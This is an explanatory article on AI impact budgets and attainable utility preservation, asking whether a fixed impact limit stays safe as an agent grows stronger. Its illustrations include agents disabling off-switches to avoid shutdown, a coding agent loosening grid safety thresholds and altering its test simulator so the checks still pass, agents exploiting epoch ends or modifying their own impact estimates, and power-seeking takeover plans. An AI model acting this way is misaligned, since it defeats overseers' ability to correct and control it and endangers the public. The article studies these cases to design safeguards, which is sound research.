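# Whether a fixed impact budget stays safe as an AI agent gets stronger, and whether small increases can cause large jumps in behaviour

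## Impact measures, budgets and optimisation power

An impact budget limits how much an AI agent may change the world while it pursues its goal. AI safety researchers proposed such limits as protection in case the agent's goal is wrong. With a tight budget, a misdirected agent should do only small damage, and its designers should still be able to notice the mistake and fix it. But a budget that keeps a weak agent harmless may not keep a strong one harmless, and a small increase in the budget or the agent's strength might change its behaviour slightly or completely.

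### Why limit impact at all

Designers seldom manage to write down everything they care about. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) gives three goals that sound harmless: making paperclips, filtering the spam in an account, and curing a person's cancer. A weak AI system with one of these goals will probably do roughly what its owner meant, but a very powerful one could stop the spam by shutting down the internet, or end the cancer by killing the patient. Nothing in the wording of the goals counts against either plan.

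Adding prohibitions one at a time helps less than it seems to. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that the list has to grow with the system's power, from "don't kill anyone" to "don't imprison anyone" and onwards. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, also imagine a factory robot with a badly written goal. Its designers can rewrite the goal once they see the robot misbehave, but by then it may have wrecked an expensive machine. Until then, Turner and colleagues want the robot to leave the factory in a state where the corrected goal is still achievable.

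Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a version of the general worry in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Their agent knows its environment and picks whichever course of action scores best on an imperfect copy of the designers' preferences. Under their conditions, virtually any fixed goal that scores outcomes leads such an agent to catastrophe, unless the designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Random behaviour is safe under the same conditions. For example, a coding agent that typed at random into an energy grid's software would struggle to get a single change accepted, let alone bring down the grid.

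The theorem depends heavily on the premise that a capable system pursuing an arbitrary goal leaves the world far worse off than an untrained system acting aimlessly. The proof offers little support for this premise. If the premise is true, the danger comes from competence applied to a wrong target, and researchers can work on broadly three things: the target, the competence, or the amount of change the agent may cause. An impact budget is an attempt to limit the amount of change.

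An impact budget is attractive because designers can use it without knowing in advance what is wrong with the agent's goal. They do need a measure that assigns large values to disasters and small values to useful work.

### Where the idea came from

In a manuscript dated 2015, Armstrong and Levinstein compared the world containing the AI with a world in which it never successfully turned on. They suggested describing both worlds by millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and penalising the AI for differences it could predict. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei and colleagues listed side effects among practical research problems, and suggested learning an impact penalty across many tasks and penalising an agent for acquiring influence. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise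 relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues split such penalties into two design choices, a baseline to compare with and a measure of deviation from it. Their own measure, relative reachability, is the average loss in how easily the agent can reach each possible state of its environment. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives the same maximum penalty for one broken vase as for a hundred. Also in 2018, Alexander Turner introduced attainable utility preservation (AUP) in the post *Towards a New Impact Measure*. AUP measures changes in the agent's ability to achieve various goals, rather than its ability to reach states.

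Most of this work used toy environments, but researchers have since applied related penalties to agents built on language models. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), such agents could do favours for one another, some of which damaged an absent team's work. A penalty on that damage cut the rate of harm among the risky favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, while the share of favours the agents granted fell from 77.5% to 70.5%. However, the experimenters penalised a harm they had already identified, whereas a full impact measure has to work for harms nobody has identified.

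### Plans, scores and the budget

A plan p is a complete course of action, from the agent's first step to its last. Its proxy utility, u(p), is its score on the goal the agent was given, which may differ from what the designers want. An impact measure is a rule that assigns each plan a number, its measured impact I(p), for how much it changes the world or what agents in the world can achieve. The impact budget, R, is the maximum measured impact the agent may have.

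Designers can apply the budget in two ways. In the constraint form, the agent takes the plan with the highest u(p) among those with I(p) ≤ R. In the penalty form, it takes the plan with the highest value of

u(p) − I(p)/R.

Suppose an agent's goal is to raise a factory's paperclip output, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and it knows of four plans. The numbers are invented.

| Plan | u | I | u − I/R, with R = 5 | u − I/R, with R = 15 |
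|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retune the machine | 0.4 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Buy a second machine | 0.6 | 3 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Seize the country's steelworks | 1.0 | 12 | −1.40 | 0.20 |

The last plan, seizing the steelworks, would horrify the designers, but it scores highest on the proxy. With R = 5, the agent buys a second machine under the constraint form and retunes the one it has under the penalty form. With R = 15, the constraint form permits seizing the steelworks, so the agent does it. Under the penalty form, it only buys the second machine. Seizing the steelworks instead would add 9 units of impact and 0.4 units of utility, so the agent does that under the penalty form only when R exceeds 9/0.4 = 22.5.

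The penalty form is the stricter of the two whenever utility runs from 0 to 1 and doing nothing has zero impact. A plan whose impact exceeds R then loses more than 1, so it scores below zero, which is worse than doing nothing. The constraint form would therefore allow any plan the penalty form selects. This result depends on the bound on utility. If u counted paperclips, the utility of making a billion of them could outweigh the penalty for nearly any amount of impact, which is why Armstrong and Levinstein ask for a bounded u.

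Krakovna and colleagues prefer penalties to constraints on other grounds. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, so a rule against ever making the starting state unreachable forbids the omelette however much anyone wants it. A penalty lets a large reward outweigh a moderate impact. Their objection is weaker against a constraint with a budget above zero, which can allow for the broken eggs. But even then, nothing discourages impact within the budget, so the agent will use all of it if that gains even slightly more utility.

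Most papers multiply the penalty by a coefficient instead of dividing it by a budget R. Armstrong and Levinstein call this coefficient μ, Krakovna and colleagues call it β, and Turner and colleagues call it λ. Each corresponds to 1/R, so a smaller coefficient means a larger budget.

### Attainable utility preservation

AUP measures impact by what the agent could do next. The designers supply a set of auxiliary goals, which need not include the one they really want. For each action, the agent estimates how well it could pursue each auxiliary goal after taking the action, and how well it could pursue the same goal after doing nothing instead. The penalty adds up the differences:

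Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here s is the current situation, a is the action, and ∅ is doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect to collect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a and then pursued that goal as well as possible, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. In the version of Turner and colleagues, the agent maximises its ordinary task reward r after a deduction:

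r(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Scale(s) is the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), so the fraction expresses the change relative to what the agent could achieve anyway.

For example, an agent with three auxiliary goals might be able to collect rewards of 8, 5 and 7 on them after doing nothing. The scale is the sum of these, 20. An action that breaks a machine changes the values to 2, 5 and 3, so the penalty is 6 + 0 + 4 = 10, or 0.5 after dividing by the scale. An action that gets the agent a master key to the building changes them to 10, 8 and 7 instead, so the penalty is 2 + 3 + 0 = 5, or 0.25 after scaling. With λ at 0.67, the default in the paper's experiments, the first action reduces the agent's reward by about 0.34 and the second by about 0.17.

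Turner and colleagues penalise an agent for gaining ability as well as for losing it, which discourages it from acquiring power. They defend this choice with the case of an agent that expects its operators to switch it off. If the agent hides or disables the switch, it becomes better able to achieve almost every goal than it would be when off, and a measure that counted only losses would not penalise this.

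The comparison with doing nothing starts afresh at every step so that the agent doesn't gain by undoing its own work. Suppose a robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. If the comparison is always with a world where the robot never acted, the intact vase keeps counting as a deviation, and the robot can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt to be smashed. With a fresh comparison at each step, the robot is penalised for the rescue only once.

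Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid environments, with a penalty for bad side effects that the agent could not observe. They drew the auxiliary goals at random, 30 by default, and found that five were enough to produce careful behaviour. They attribute this to overlap between abilities. Breaking a vase, for example, interferes with every goal that involves vases, including goals nobody listed. The result is encouraging, but a grid with one crate offers few opportunities for subtle damage. A version that learned by trial and error, without a model for looking ahead, failed the off-switch test. It compared situations only one step ahead, so disabling a switch whose effect lay two steps away incurred almost no penalty.

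### A budget counted in paperclips

A raw AUP penalty is hard to interpret. Nobody has an intuition for whether 0.003 is a lot. Turner's 2018 post deals with this by choosing a reference action. The designers build a device that, on a signal from the agent, spends a tiny amount of energy and makes one paperclip. The penalty for sending the signal becomes the unit of impact, and the designers pick a whole number N of such units as the budget. The agent scores a plan by its utility, between 0 and 1, minus the scaled penalties of all the actions in it:

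u(plan) − Σₖ Penalty(aₖ) / (N × unit)

This is the penalty form with R = N × unit and measured impact equal to the sum of the penalties over the plan. If the paperclip signal measures 0.0002 and N is 50, R is 0.01. A plan whose penalties sum to 0.004 loses 0.4 of utility. A plan whose penalties sum to 0.012 loses 1.2, so the agent would rather do nothing.

An agent could try to loosen such a budget by making paperclips harder to make, which would inflate the unit. To prevent this, Turner applies a flat penalty of 1.01, more than any plan can gain, to every action the agent expects to raise the unit. He also suggests using the smallest non-zero impact among some 50 similar reference actions, in case making the paperclip has unusually large consequences. The agent re-estimates the unit at every step, which becomes important as the agent gets stronger. Turner advises starting with a small N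 and raising it slowly. Within this scheme he can prove a ceiling on the agent's measured impact, but not that everything under the ceiling is harmless, because that depends on how well the measure tracks harm.

### What makes an agent stronger

Optimisation power is how well an agent finds and carries out plans that score highly on its goal. An agent can gain it in several ways, with different effects in the factory example.

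A stronger agent can find more plans. Under the constraint form with R = 15, an agent that has thought of only the first three plans in the table buys a second machine and looks safe. After a longer search it finds the fourth plan, which also fits the budget, and seizes the steelworks.

It can also choose better among the plans it already knows. The agent may have already known about the steelworks plan but expected it to fail half the time, giving it an expected utility of 0.5, below the second machine's 0.6. If the agent then works out how to make the plan succeed reliably, it will choose the steelworks instead. Better knowledge can also make an agent more cautious. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) counts the agent's world model as one of the three components of any low-impact scheme, along with the baseline and the measure, because the agent has to predict its impact before it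 can limit it. An ignorant agent may exceed its budget without noticing. Turner conjectured that AUP would be less reliable for less intelligent agents, since they would miss the connections between their abilities to achieve different goals.

Finally, it can command more resources, such as money, computing power, machinery and access to other people's systems. This changes the entries in the table themselves. A richer agent might get 0.8 out of the second machine where a poorer one gets 0.6, and some new plans become possible. These gains often arrive together, since extra computing power also allows longer searches and better forecasts. The agent that Marklund and colleagues model is an extreme case of the first two gains, because it considers every available policy and knows its environment.

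Raising an agent's budget differs from strengthening the agent under a fixed budget. When designers raise R, the limit changes but the table does not. In the constraint form, the set of permitted plans can only grow, so the proxy utility of the chosen plan never falls, although its value to the designers may fall a long way. Armstrong and Levinstein feared that a single small increase could cause such a fall. When the agent gets stronger, the table changes while R stays the same. Designers raise R on purpose and can watch what follows, whereas an agent may gain strength from further learning or new hardware without anyone reconsidering R. Designers who had gradually raised R to 15 with the agent that knew three plans would have seen nothing worse than a second machine, and would have learned nothing about the steelworks from their tests.

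## Why the same budget can buy more for a stronger agent

The factory agent that found the steelworks plan had the same budget of 15 before and after the discovery. The same thing can happen under any impact budget, for these reasons:

1. The budget limits measured impact, not harm.
2. At each level of measured impact, a stronger agent has at least as many plans available as a weaker one.
3. Among the plans the budget allows, the agent takes the one that scores best on its proxy utility.
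4. So a budget that kept the weaker agent safe may not keep the stronger one safe.

Under the penalty form, the agent subtracts I/R from each plan's score before comparing plans, but it still picks the highest-scoring one, so much the same argument applies.

Measured impact differs from harm because impact measures compare the world with a baseline, usually one where the agent does nothing. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that researchers who study side effects use this baseline to measure and restrain change, not to judge how well the agent performs. A vaccination campaign and an epidemic can both be far from the baseline. Good and bad changes can also both be close to it, and the budget treats them alike.

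Marklund and colleagues describe a harmful plan that takes skill to find. A coding agent maintains the software of an energy grid, and its score depends on how few outages occur and whether its code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The outage count falls, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. An impact measure that counted code changes might register only a few edited numbers, while one that forecast the effects on the grid could register a large impact.

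### The worst available plan and the chosen plan

A stronger agent can usually do whatever a weaker one can, simply by acting like it. If its permitted plans include all of the weaker agent's, the most harmful of them must be at least as bad as before. However, the agent doesn't choose plans for their harm, so the harm it actually causes can go either way. Here are some more invented numbers for the factory, with R = 5 and a column for harm, which the agent ignores:

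| Plan | u | I | Harm | Which agents can find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retune the machine | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | Weak, medium, strong |
| Buy a second machine | 0.6 | 3 | 1 | Weak, medium, strong |
| Buy a second machine and run both without dust filters | 0.8 | 4 | 9 | Medium, strong |
| Redesign the clip to use less wire | 0.9 | 2 | 0 | Strong |

Under the constraint form, the weak agent buys a second machine, the medium agent removes the dust filters, and the strong agent redesigns the clip. These plans cause harm of 1, 9 and 0 respectively, while the worst harm available to each agent is 1, 9 and 9. The strong agent is harmless here only because its highest-scoring plan happens to be a good one. With a slightly different proxy, removing the filters could score highest again.

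The penalty form delays the problem. With R = 5, the medium agent only retunes its machine, because that scores 0.20 and removing the filters scores 0. With R = 10, it removes the filters, because that now scores 0.40 and retuning scores 0.30.

The claim that a stronger agent has more plans at every level of impact is most secure when the added strength comes from longer searches or extra resources. Better forecasting can remove plans from those that fit the budget. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob partly because of this, and Alice wins. Armstrong and Levinstein think the breakfast should count as low impact, since many minor events could have swung the election, and they propose counting only changes that the AI could predict.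 But an AI that could predict this voter would have to count the apricots as a change of government, which would put the same breakfast over its budget.

AUP complicates the comparison further because its measure of impact includes the agent's own abilities. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner conjectures that AUP steeply penalises general self-improvement, since a more capable agent could do better on nearly every goal. The agent incurs the larger of two penalties, one calculated right after the action and one after the plan ends, so a temporary improvement is penalised even if it fades before the plan ends. Turner expects the agent to make only the small, task-specific improvements it needs, though he has no formal proof of this. The penalty applies only to strength the agent acquires through its own actions. If designers install faster hardware, the agent has it whether it acts or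 does nothing, so the comparison shows no change.

### A solar system's worth of computing matter

In one demanding test of an impact measure, the agent suddenly gains perfect control over every particle in the universe. The measure passes if the agent still can't have a large influence without registering a high impact. AUP passes trivially, as Turner explains in the 2018 post. An all-powerful agent can undo anything, so making a paperclip no longer changes what it can achieve, and the reference unit falls to zero. AUP then applies a penalty of 1.01 to every action, so the agent does nothing.

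Turner calls this result trivial and considers a less extreme agent, with a solar system's worth of matter arranged for computing. He expects its penalties to stay roughly the same because the agent keeps recalculating the reference unit. It therefore has the same impact budget, but it might make several times as many paperclips because it can use that budget more efficiently. Suppose the budget is 50 units, each equal to the impact of one paperclip from the reference device. If the agent invents a process with a fifth of the impact per clip, the same budget covers 250 clips.

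The extra 200 clips are harmless if the clips themselves don't hurt anyone and the lower measured impact per clip reflects a real reduction, not a shift towards damage that the measure misses, such as a solvent that leaks slowly into the groundwater. Both conditions seem plausible for a few hundred paperclips. They are less plausible for an agent that writes messages pressuring people to donate money. With a process five times as efficient, that agent could pressure five times as many people for the same measured impact.

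So designers could ask whether they would still be happy with five or a thousand times the output at the same measured impact. If not, they need to limit output as well as impact. Turner hopes only that a safe impact measure would make arbitrarily intelligent agents with bad goals do small bad things instead of big ones.

### Budgets below the catastrophe floor

The argument shows only that a budget may fail as the agent gets stronger. An agent of any strength will never choose a catastrophic plan if its budget, R, is below the catastrophe floor, F. This floor is the lowest measured impact of any catastrophic plan, including plans nobody has thought of.

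Under the constraint form, this follows immediately because the agent can only take plans with I ≤ R, and every catastrophic plan has I ≥ F > R. For the penalty form, suppose that utility lies between 0 and 1, and that doing nothing has zero utility and zero measured impact.

- Doing nothing scores 0 − 0/R = 0.
- The agent can always do nothing, so its chosen plan p must score at least as well: u(p) − I(p)/R ≥ 0.
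- Rearranging gives I(p) ≤ R × u(p).
- Since u(p) is at most 1, I(p) ≤ R.
- Every catastrophic plan has I ≥ F > R, so p is not catastrophic.

The proof doesn't depend on how many plans the agent knows, how well it searches or what it owns. A stronger agent has more plans to consider, but the same inequality applies to whichever one it picks. The third line also gives a tighter bound than the conclusion requires. A plan with a utility of 0.6 can use at most 60% of the budget, since otherwise the agent would rather do nothing.

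The limit assumes that doing nothing earns no utility and has no measured impact. If doing nothing earns utility u₀, the limit tightens to R × (u(p) − u₀). If it has measured impact I₀, the limit loosens to R × u(p) + I₀. AUP avoids this loosening because it compares every action with doing nothing, so doing nothing has zero penalty by definition.

The floor protects only against catastrophes, so lesser harms can still grow with the agent's strength. For example, with R = 5 and F = 12, the medium factory agent can remove the dust filters under the constraint form if the designers don't class the result as a catastrophe. The proof also relies on the agent's own estimates of impact, which may be wrong.

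Finding out what F is poses a more serious difficulty. Tests on a weak agent show designers only the catastrophes that this agent can find, and considering more plans can lower the impact of the least impactful catastrophe but never raise it. In the factory, the least impactful known catastrophe might be seizing the steelworks, at 12. A stronger agent might find a way to seize it with a few forged contracts, at a measured impact of 4. F would then have been at most 4 all along, and a budget of 5 would have been unsafe even while the tests went well. To be confident about F, designers need an argument about the impact measure that covers plans nobody has found. Researchers disagree about whether any measure has an F high enough to leave room for useful work.

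### Why utility has to be bounded

A reader of Turner's work used an extreme example to argue for a constraint on impact instead of a penalty. Suppose the AI finds a plan with an impact of 10⁵⁰ and a utility of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which probably involves taking over the universe. The reader didn't want the AI to carry out this plan.

With R = 5, the penalty for this plan is 2 × 10⁴⁹, which is negligible next to its utility of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. The proof no longer holds, because it assumes that utility is at most 1. The agent's choice still satisfies I(p) ≤ R × u(p), but the right-hand side now has no upper limit. To make this plan worse than doing nothing, the designers would have to set R below 10⁻⁹⁵⁰. A plan with an impact of 1 would then need a utility above 10⁹⁵⁰ to be worth doing, so the agent would never do anything useful. This problem wouldn't show up in a weak agent, because it couldn't find such plans.

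Turner replied that utility in his scheme lies between 0 and 1, so the universe plan gains at most 1 and loses 2 × 10⁴⁹. He also said there are good theoretical reasons not to use constraints, but didn't give them in the reply.

Dividing every utility by an enormous number isn't enough to fix the problem. If the designers rescale the goal so that 10¹⁰⁰⁰ paperclips count as 1, a good day's production counts as practically nothing. A plan beats doing nothing only if R exceeds the plan's impact divided by its utility (I/u). If retuning the machine has an impact of 1 and a utility of 0.4, R has to exceed 2.5. If rescaling cuts the utility to 0.000001, R has to exceed a million, far above a catastrophe floor of 12, so the agent would do nothing at every safe budget.

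For this reason, Armstrong and Levinstein also want the agent to be able to get close to the upper bound on performance fairly easily. For example, the paperclip goal could reach its maximum once the factory makes 10,000 clips a day. The agent would then gain nothing from making more, and a modest plan could achieve most of the available utility. The penalty should have no upper bound, so that more impact always increases it.

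### Penalties that shrink as the agent gains power

The proof assumes that R and the measure stay fixed. But if the penalty depends on the agent's power, the effective budget can grow without anyone raising it. This can happen with the version of AUP that Turner and colleagues tested in 2019, which divides the penalty by the reward the agent could collect anyway. An action that shifts the attainable reward by 5 gets a penalty of 0.5 when the divisor is 10 but only 0.05 when it is 100, so for that action the agent effectively has ten times the budget.

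This wouldn't matter if the shifts always grew in proportion to the agent's power, since a shift of 50 divided by 100 still gives a penalty of 0.5. But Turner suspects they don't for very capable agents. He thinks even confining a superintelligent agent to a sealed environment would barely reduce the reward it could attain. If so, almost nothing short of switching the agent off would change its attainable reward by much, and dividing by a large number would shrink these small changes further.

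Equal shifts may also differ in how dangerous they are. Turner guesses that an agent could go from 0.5 to 0.9 of the maximum reward by being more useful and taking basic security precautions, but that going from 0.9 to 0.99 probably involves taking power away from people. Dividing each shift by the agent's starting level gives 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for the first and 0.09/0.9 = 0.1 for the second, so the more worrying change uses an eighth as much of the budget.

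Turner's repair is to divide by the disadvantage of inaction. This is the difference between what the agent can achieve by acting optimally from now on and what it can achieve if it first wastes a step. He changed other parts of the penalty as well, so that it concerns the agent's own goal instead of auxiliary goals, ignores reward from the current step, and counts only gains in ability:

λ × max(V(after a) − V(after ∅), 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, ∅))

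V is the most reward the agent can expect to collect on its own goal from a given situation, and Q(s, ∅) is the most it can expect if it does nothing for one step first. To see the effect of the new divisor, ignore discounting and suppose that waiting brings no immediate reward:

| | Weak agent | Strong agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attainable reward now | 10 | 100 |
| After waiting one step | 9.5 | 99.5 |
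| After the action | 9.9 | 99.9 |
| Gain divided by attainable reward after waiting | 0.042 | 0.004 |
| Gain divided by disadvantage of inaction | 0.8 | 0.8 |

For the same gain over waiting, the strong agent's penalty is about a tenth of the weak agent's under the old divisor and equal to it under the new one. If doing nothing is optimal, the new divisor is zero, and Turner has the agent do nothing.

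Turner tested the revised penalty on the small grid world with the off-switch. The earlier learning agent disabled the switch and finished the level whenever λ was 1 or less, but the agent with the revised penalty did so only when λ was 0.125 or less. A smaller λ means a larger budget, so the revision stopped the agent from disabling the switch at larger budgets than before. The test covered only one toy level.

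Turner also expects the new divisor to help when the designers plan to switch the agent off in five minutes. The penalty compares acting with a single step of inaction, and one idle step hardly affects whether the agent can still prevent the shutdown, so preventing it would incur almost no penalty under the old divisor. The new divisor gives the agent a significant penalty for staying close to its optimal plan, even if its attainable reward barely changes.

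The paperclip unit in *Towards a New Impact Measure* deals with growing power differently. Suppose an agent has 1,000 units of resources, making a paperclip uses one, and a plan's measured impact is the share of resources it uses. The reference unit is then 0.001, and a budget of 50 reference units is 0.05, which lets the agent use up to 50 units of resources. If its resources then grow to a million units and the reference unit stays at 0.001, the same budget lets it use 50,000. If it recalculates the reference unit as 0.000001, the budget falls to 0.00005 and the limit is again 50 units of resources.

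Turner also suggests that the agent use the smallest non-zero reference unit it has ever calculated, so that its budget can shrink but never grow. In the example, an agent that lost its fortune and went back to 1,000 units of resources could use only 0.05 of a unit, so it would do almost nothing. This is inconvenient, but safer than a budget that grows when the agent has strange beliefs about its circumstances.

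A budget could also loosen if the agent changed how it predicts its impact. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that the agent calculates the penalty with its own probability estimates, and that an agent able to modify itself might alter the part that makes them. Even a change to how it processes incoming data could alter the penalty if the designers had defined the penalty sloppily. Armstrong and Levinstein are not fully reassured by the argument that an agent committed to low impact would make sure its future versions were committed too.

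### Budgets that renew, and budgets held by many copies

An agent can also exceed its budget by making a new plan every time the last one fails. Turner's 2018 post gives the example of a button that the agent expects to yield some utility for a small penalty. No single plan would include many presses, because the penalties add up. But if the agent presses the button and gets nothing, it can plan again as though it had never pressed it, and an unlucky agent could go on indefinitely. Turner's solution is to keep a running total of past penalties and subtract it from every plan that involves doing anything, so that doing nothing always scores highest once the total uses up the budget.

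The running total resets to zero at the end of each epoch, which is a fixed period. Turner suggests making it far longer than the agent's plans, such as a hundred years, but designers who wanted steady work from an agent might prefer a month. With a monthly budget of 5, the agent could have a measured impact of 60 in a year, even though the catastrophe floor is 12. The proof only covers each month separately.

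Turner's agent never plans beyond the current epoch, so it wouldn't deliberately split one large project into monthly pieces. Separate projects could still add up, especially because AUP compares each action with doing nothing from the present situation, so changes made in January are part of the starting point in February. A stronger agent would also get more done with each month's budget. A list of doubts on Turner's website, *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, includes the worry that it isn't clear how limiting impact would stop things from gradually going wrong.

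The agent can also exploit the end of the epoch. As the end approaches, the penalty covers less of an action's long-term effects, so the agent may wait until late to do something with lasting consequences, or delay the consequences until after the epoch ends. Turner suggests that operators could commit to shutting down an agent that does nothing for a long time and then starts acting, but he leaves open how far to trust this safeguard.

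Copies cause a similar problem. AUP penalises an agent for building a powerful successor, because the comparison with doing nothing includes whatever the successor would do, but it doesn't penalise an agent for copies that its designers make. If 100 factories each run a copy with a budget of R, and their impacts add up, the total can reach 100R. Keeping the total below a floor of 12 requires R < 0.12, which is too small for any copy even to retune its machine, since retuning has an impact of 1.

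The impacts of several agents don't always add up to their combined impact, which can make a budget more or less safe. Suppose a disaster needs three agents, and each knows that the others will do their part. Any one of them could prevent the disaster by refusing, so each counts the whole disaster as its own impact, and a budget below the floor stops all three. But suppose 100 factories, each run by an agent, draw water from a river that runs dry if 60 or more draw from it. If all 100 do, the river would still be dry without any one of them, so each agent can correctly put its own impact on the river at zero.

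Armstrong and Levinstein deliberately use a similar gap to get a large benefit from low-impact AIs. In their example, a laser must deflect an approaching asteroid. One AI, Alice, calculates the laser's x-coordinate, and another, Bob, calculates the y-coordinate. Each optimises only for worlds where the other is switched off. In those worlds the laser misses, so giving the correct coordinate has a low impact, and each AI gives it. Both are in fact switched on, so the laser hits the asteroid.

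They also note that a series of low-impact AIs could have a large impact that nobody wanted. They suggest making the AIs indifferent to one another's existence and outputs, but call this a patch for one issue. Indifference might stop the AIs from deliberately pooling their budgets, but it doesn't limit their combined impact, as the factories on the river show.

Different developers may also choose different budgets. *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* describes a world where people know how to build powerful AI but not how to align it. In that scenario, the first person to set the budget too high or abandon the impact measure causes a catastrophe. If each of 50 developers independently had a 2% chance of making this mistake, the chance that at least one would make it is about 64%.

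### Doing the same work with less impact

Greater strength can also make an agent safer. A clumsy agent may knock over a vase on its way across a room, while a more skilful one walks around it. The penalty form rewards this skill because every unit of impact the agent avoids improves its score. The constraint form doesn't, because the agent ignores any impact within its budget.

A small model shows how much difference this makes. Suppose n batches of paperclips have a utility of n/(n + 1), so that each extra batch adds less than the last, and each batch has a measured impact of c. A stronger agent has a lower c. Under the constraint form, the agent makes as many batches as the budget allows, which is R/c. Under the penalty form, it stops when further production would add less utility than penalty, at √(R/c) − 1 batches. With R = 4:

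| Impact per batch, c | Batches (penalty form) | Total impact (penalty form) | Batches (constraint form) | Total impact (constraint form) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 | 16 | 4 |
| 0.04 | 9 | 0.36 | 100 | 4 |

Under the penalty form, total impact rises at first, because the weakest agent can't do anything worth its penalty. It then falls as the agent gets more efficient, although output keeps growing. Under the constraint form, the agent always uses the whole budget, so any gain in efficiency goes into making more paperclips. Any harm from each batch that the measure misses adds up as output grows. If each batch does one unit of such harm, the total rises from 0 to 9 units under the penalty form and from 1 to 100 under the constraint form.

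Experiments in constrained reinforcement learning offer some related evidence. The agent learns by trial and error to collect reward while keeping a separate cost below a budget. This resembles the constraint form, although the cost covers particular hazards the designers named in advance. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) introduces a training method called UCP and compares it with older methods on 16 simulated navigation tasks, all with a cost budget of 25. Agents trained with UCP earned more reward at a lower cost, so a better-trained agent needn't do more damage to get better results.

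The same researchers also trained agents with an older method, PPOSaute, using a budget of 5 instead of 25. On a task with a simulated four-legged robot, the average cost fell from 17.5 to 3.9, while the reward barely changed, from 2,711 to 2,704. The agent with the larger budget incurred more than four times the cost for almost no benefit, as the constraint form would lead one to expect. Across all 22 tasks, the smaller budget reduced the average cost, usually with the same or slightly lower reward. But PPOSaute stayed within the budget of 5 in five of the six speed tasks and none of the 16 navigation tasks. The amount an agent uses can therefore be quite different from the budget its designers set, even when the cost is something simple that they chose themselves.

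## Whether catastrophes always register as high impact

A budget below the catastrophe floor, F, is safe for an agent of any strength, but it allows useful work only if F is high enough. If even one catastrophic plan has almost no measured impact, F is almost zero and no useful budget is safe. Turner argues that a good measure can rule out such plans, because AI systems would cause catastrophes by gaining power, which a measure can penalise. His critics have described several ways a capable agent could do enormous harm while its measured impact stays low.

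### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

Turner calls an event a catastrophe for someone if it destroys their ability to get what they want. Some events are catastrophes only for agents with peculiar goals. For example, tying a shoelace would be a catastrophe for an agent that valued only universes where nobody had ever tied one. An objective catastrophe, such as an asteroid strike, destroys the abilities of many agents at once, whatever their goals. He thinks most human catastrophes are objective, since people who still have energy, time, resources and skill can usually build a good future.

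His catastrophic convergence conjecture reads: "Unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives." An optimal policy is a course of action that scores as well as possible on the goal. A goal is unaligned if some of its optimal policies do things people don't want. Power is the ability to achieve goals in general. Money, machinery and freedom from interference help with nearly any goal, so an agent following an optimal policy has a reason to take them from people.

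Turner conjectures that catastrophic policies usually score well because they gain power, but allows for exceptions. A goal may be unaligned without being dangerous if doing nothing is the best way to achieve it. A goal of hurting people is dangerous in itself. An AI system could also mismanage a power grid and accidentally set off a nuclear war.

Alex Turner conjectures that unaligned goals tend to lead to catastrophe because they give an agent reasons to seek power. If so, a measure that penalises gains in power should assign large values to catastrophes and small values to ordinary work. Turner imagines a paperclip agent that makes its production slightly more efficient but doesn't build lots of factories or copy itself. He put the probability of the conjecture at 70%. If it is true, he thought there was an 85% chance that penalising power, in the intuitive sense of the word, would prevent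 catastrophe. But he gave only a 25% chance that a simple formula for avoiding catastrophe exists.

*Towards a New Impact Measure* proves that an agent can't change how well it could achieve its own goal without also changing how well it could achieve at least one other goal. So if the agent takes every computable goal into account, it can't improve its prospects without some penalty. This doesn't establish that a catastrophe gets a large penalty. A real agent would also use only a short list of auxiliary goals, which might not include the affected goal.

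Other theorems concern the tendency to seek power. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* cites four papers from 2015 to 2023 that try to formalize this tendency, including two that Turner co-wrote. Turner regards his theorems as informative, but notes that they apply only to optimal policies in fully observable environments, which isn't realistic. He has also added a warning to his posts on the conjecture because they treat a reward function as the agent's goal. He now thinks that rewards during training shape an AI system but do not necessarily become its goal.

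The conjecture, if true, explains why the best plan for an unaligned goal tends to be catastrophic when the agent has no impact budget. It doesn't settle how high F is, because an agent with a budget looks for the best plan among those with low measured impact, and F depends on the worst of these. One reader gave Turner the example of an AI health assistant whose score is highest when the patient is dead, because dead people can't get sick. Killing the patient wouldn't gain the assistant any power. Turner agreed that an agent might do such things, but said they weren't catastrophes in his sense. That answer works for one patient, but not for an assistant that looks after everyone and finds an easy way to kill them all.

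### Auxiliary goals that miss the agent's power

Designers have to choose which of the agent's abilities the penalty tracks. One natural choice is the ability to survive, measured with an auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the agent is active. Turner considers this ability a good proxy for power because getting rich, avoiding shutdown and taking over the world all improve an agent's chances of surviving.

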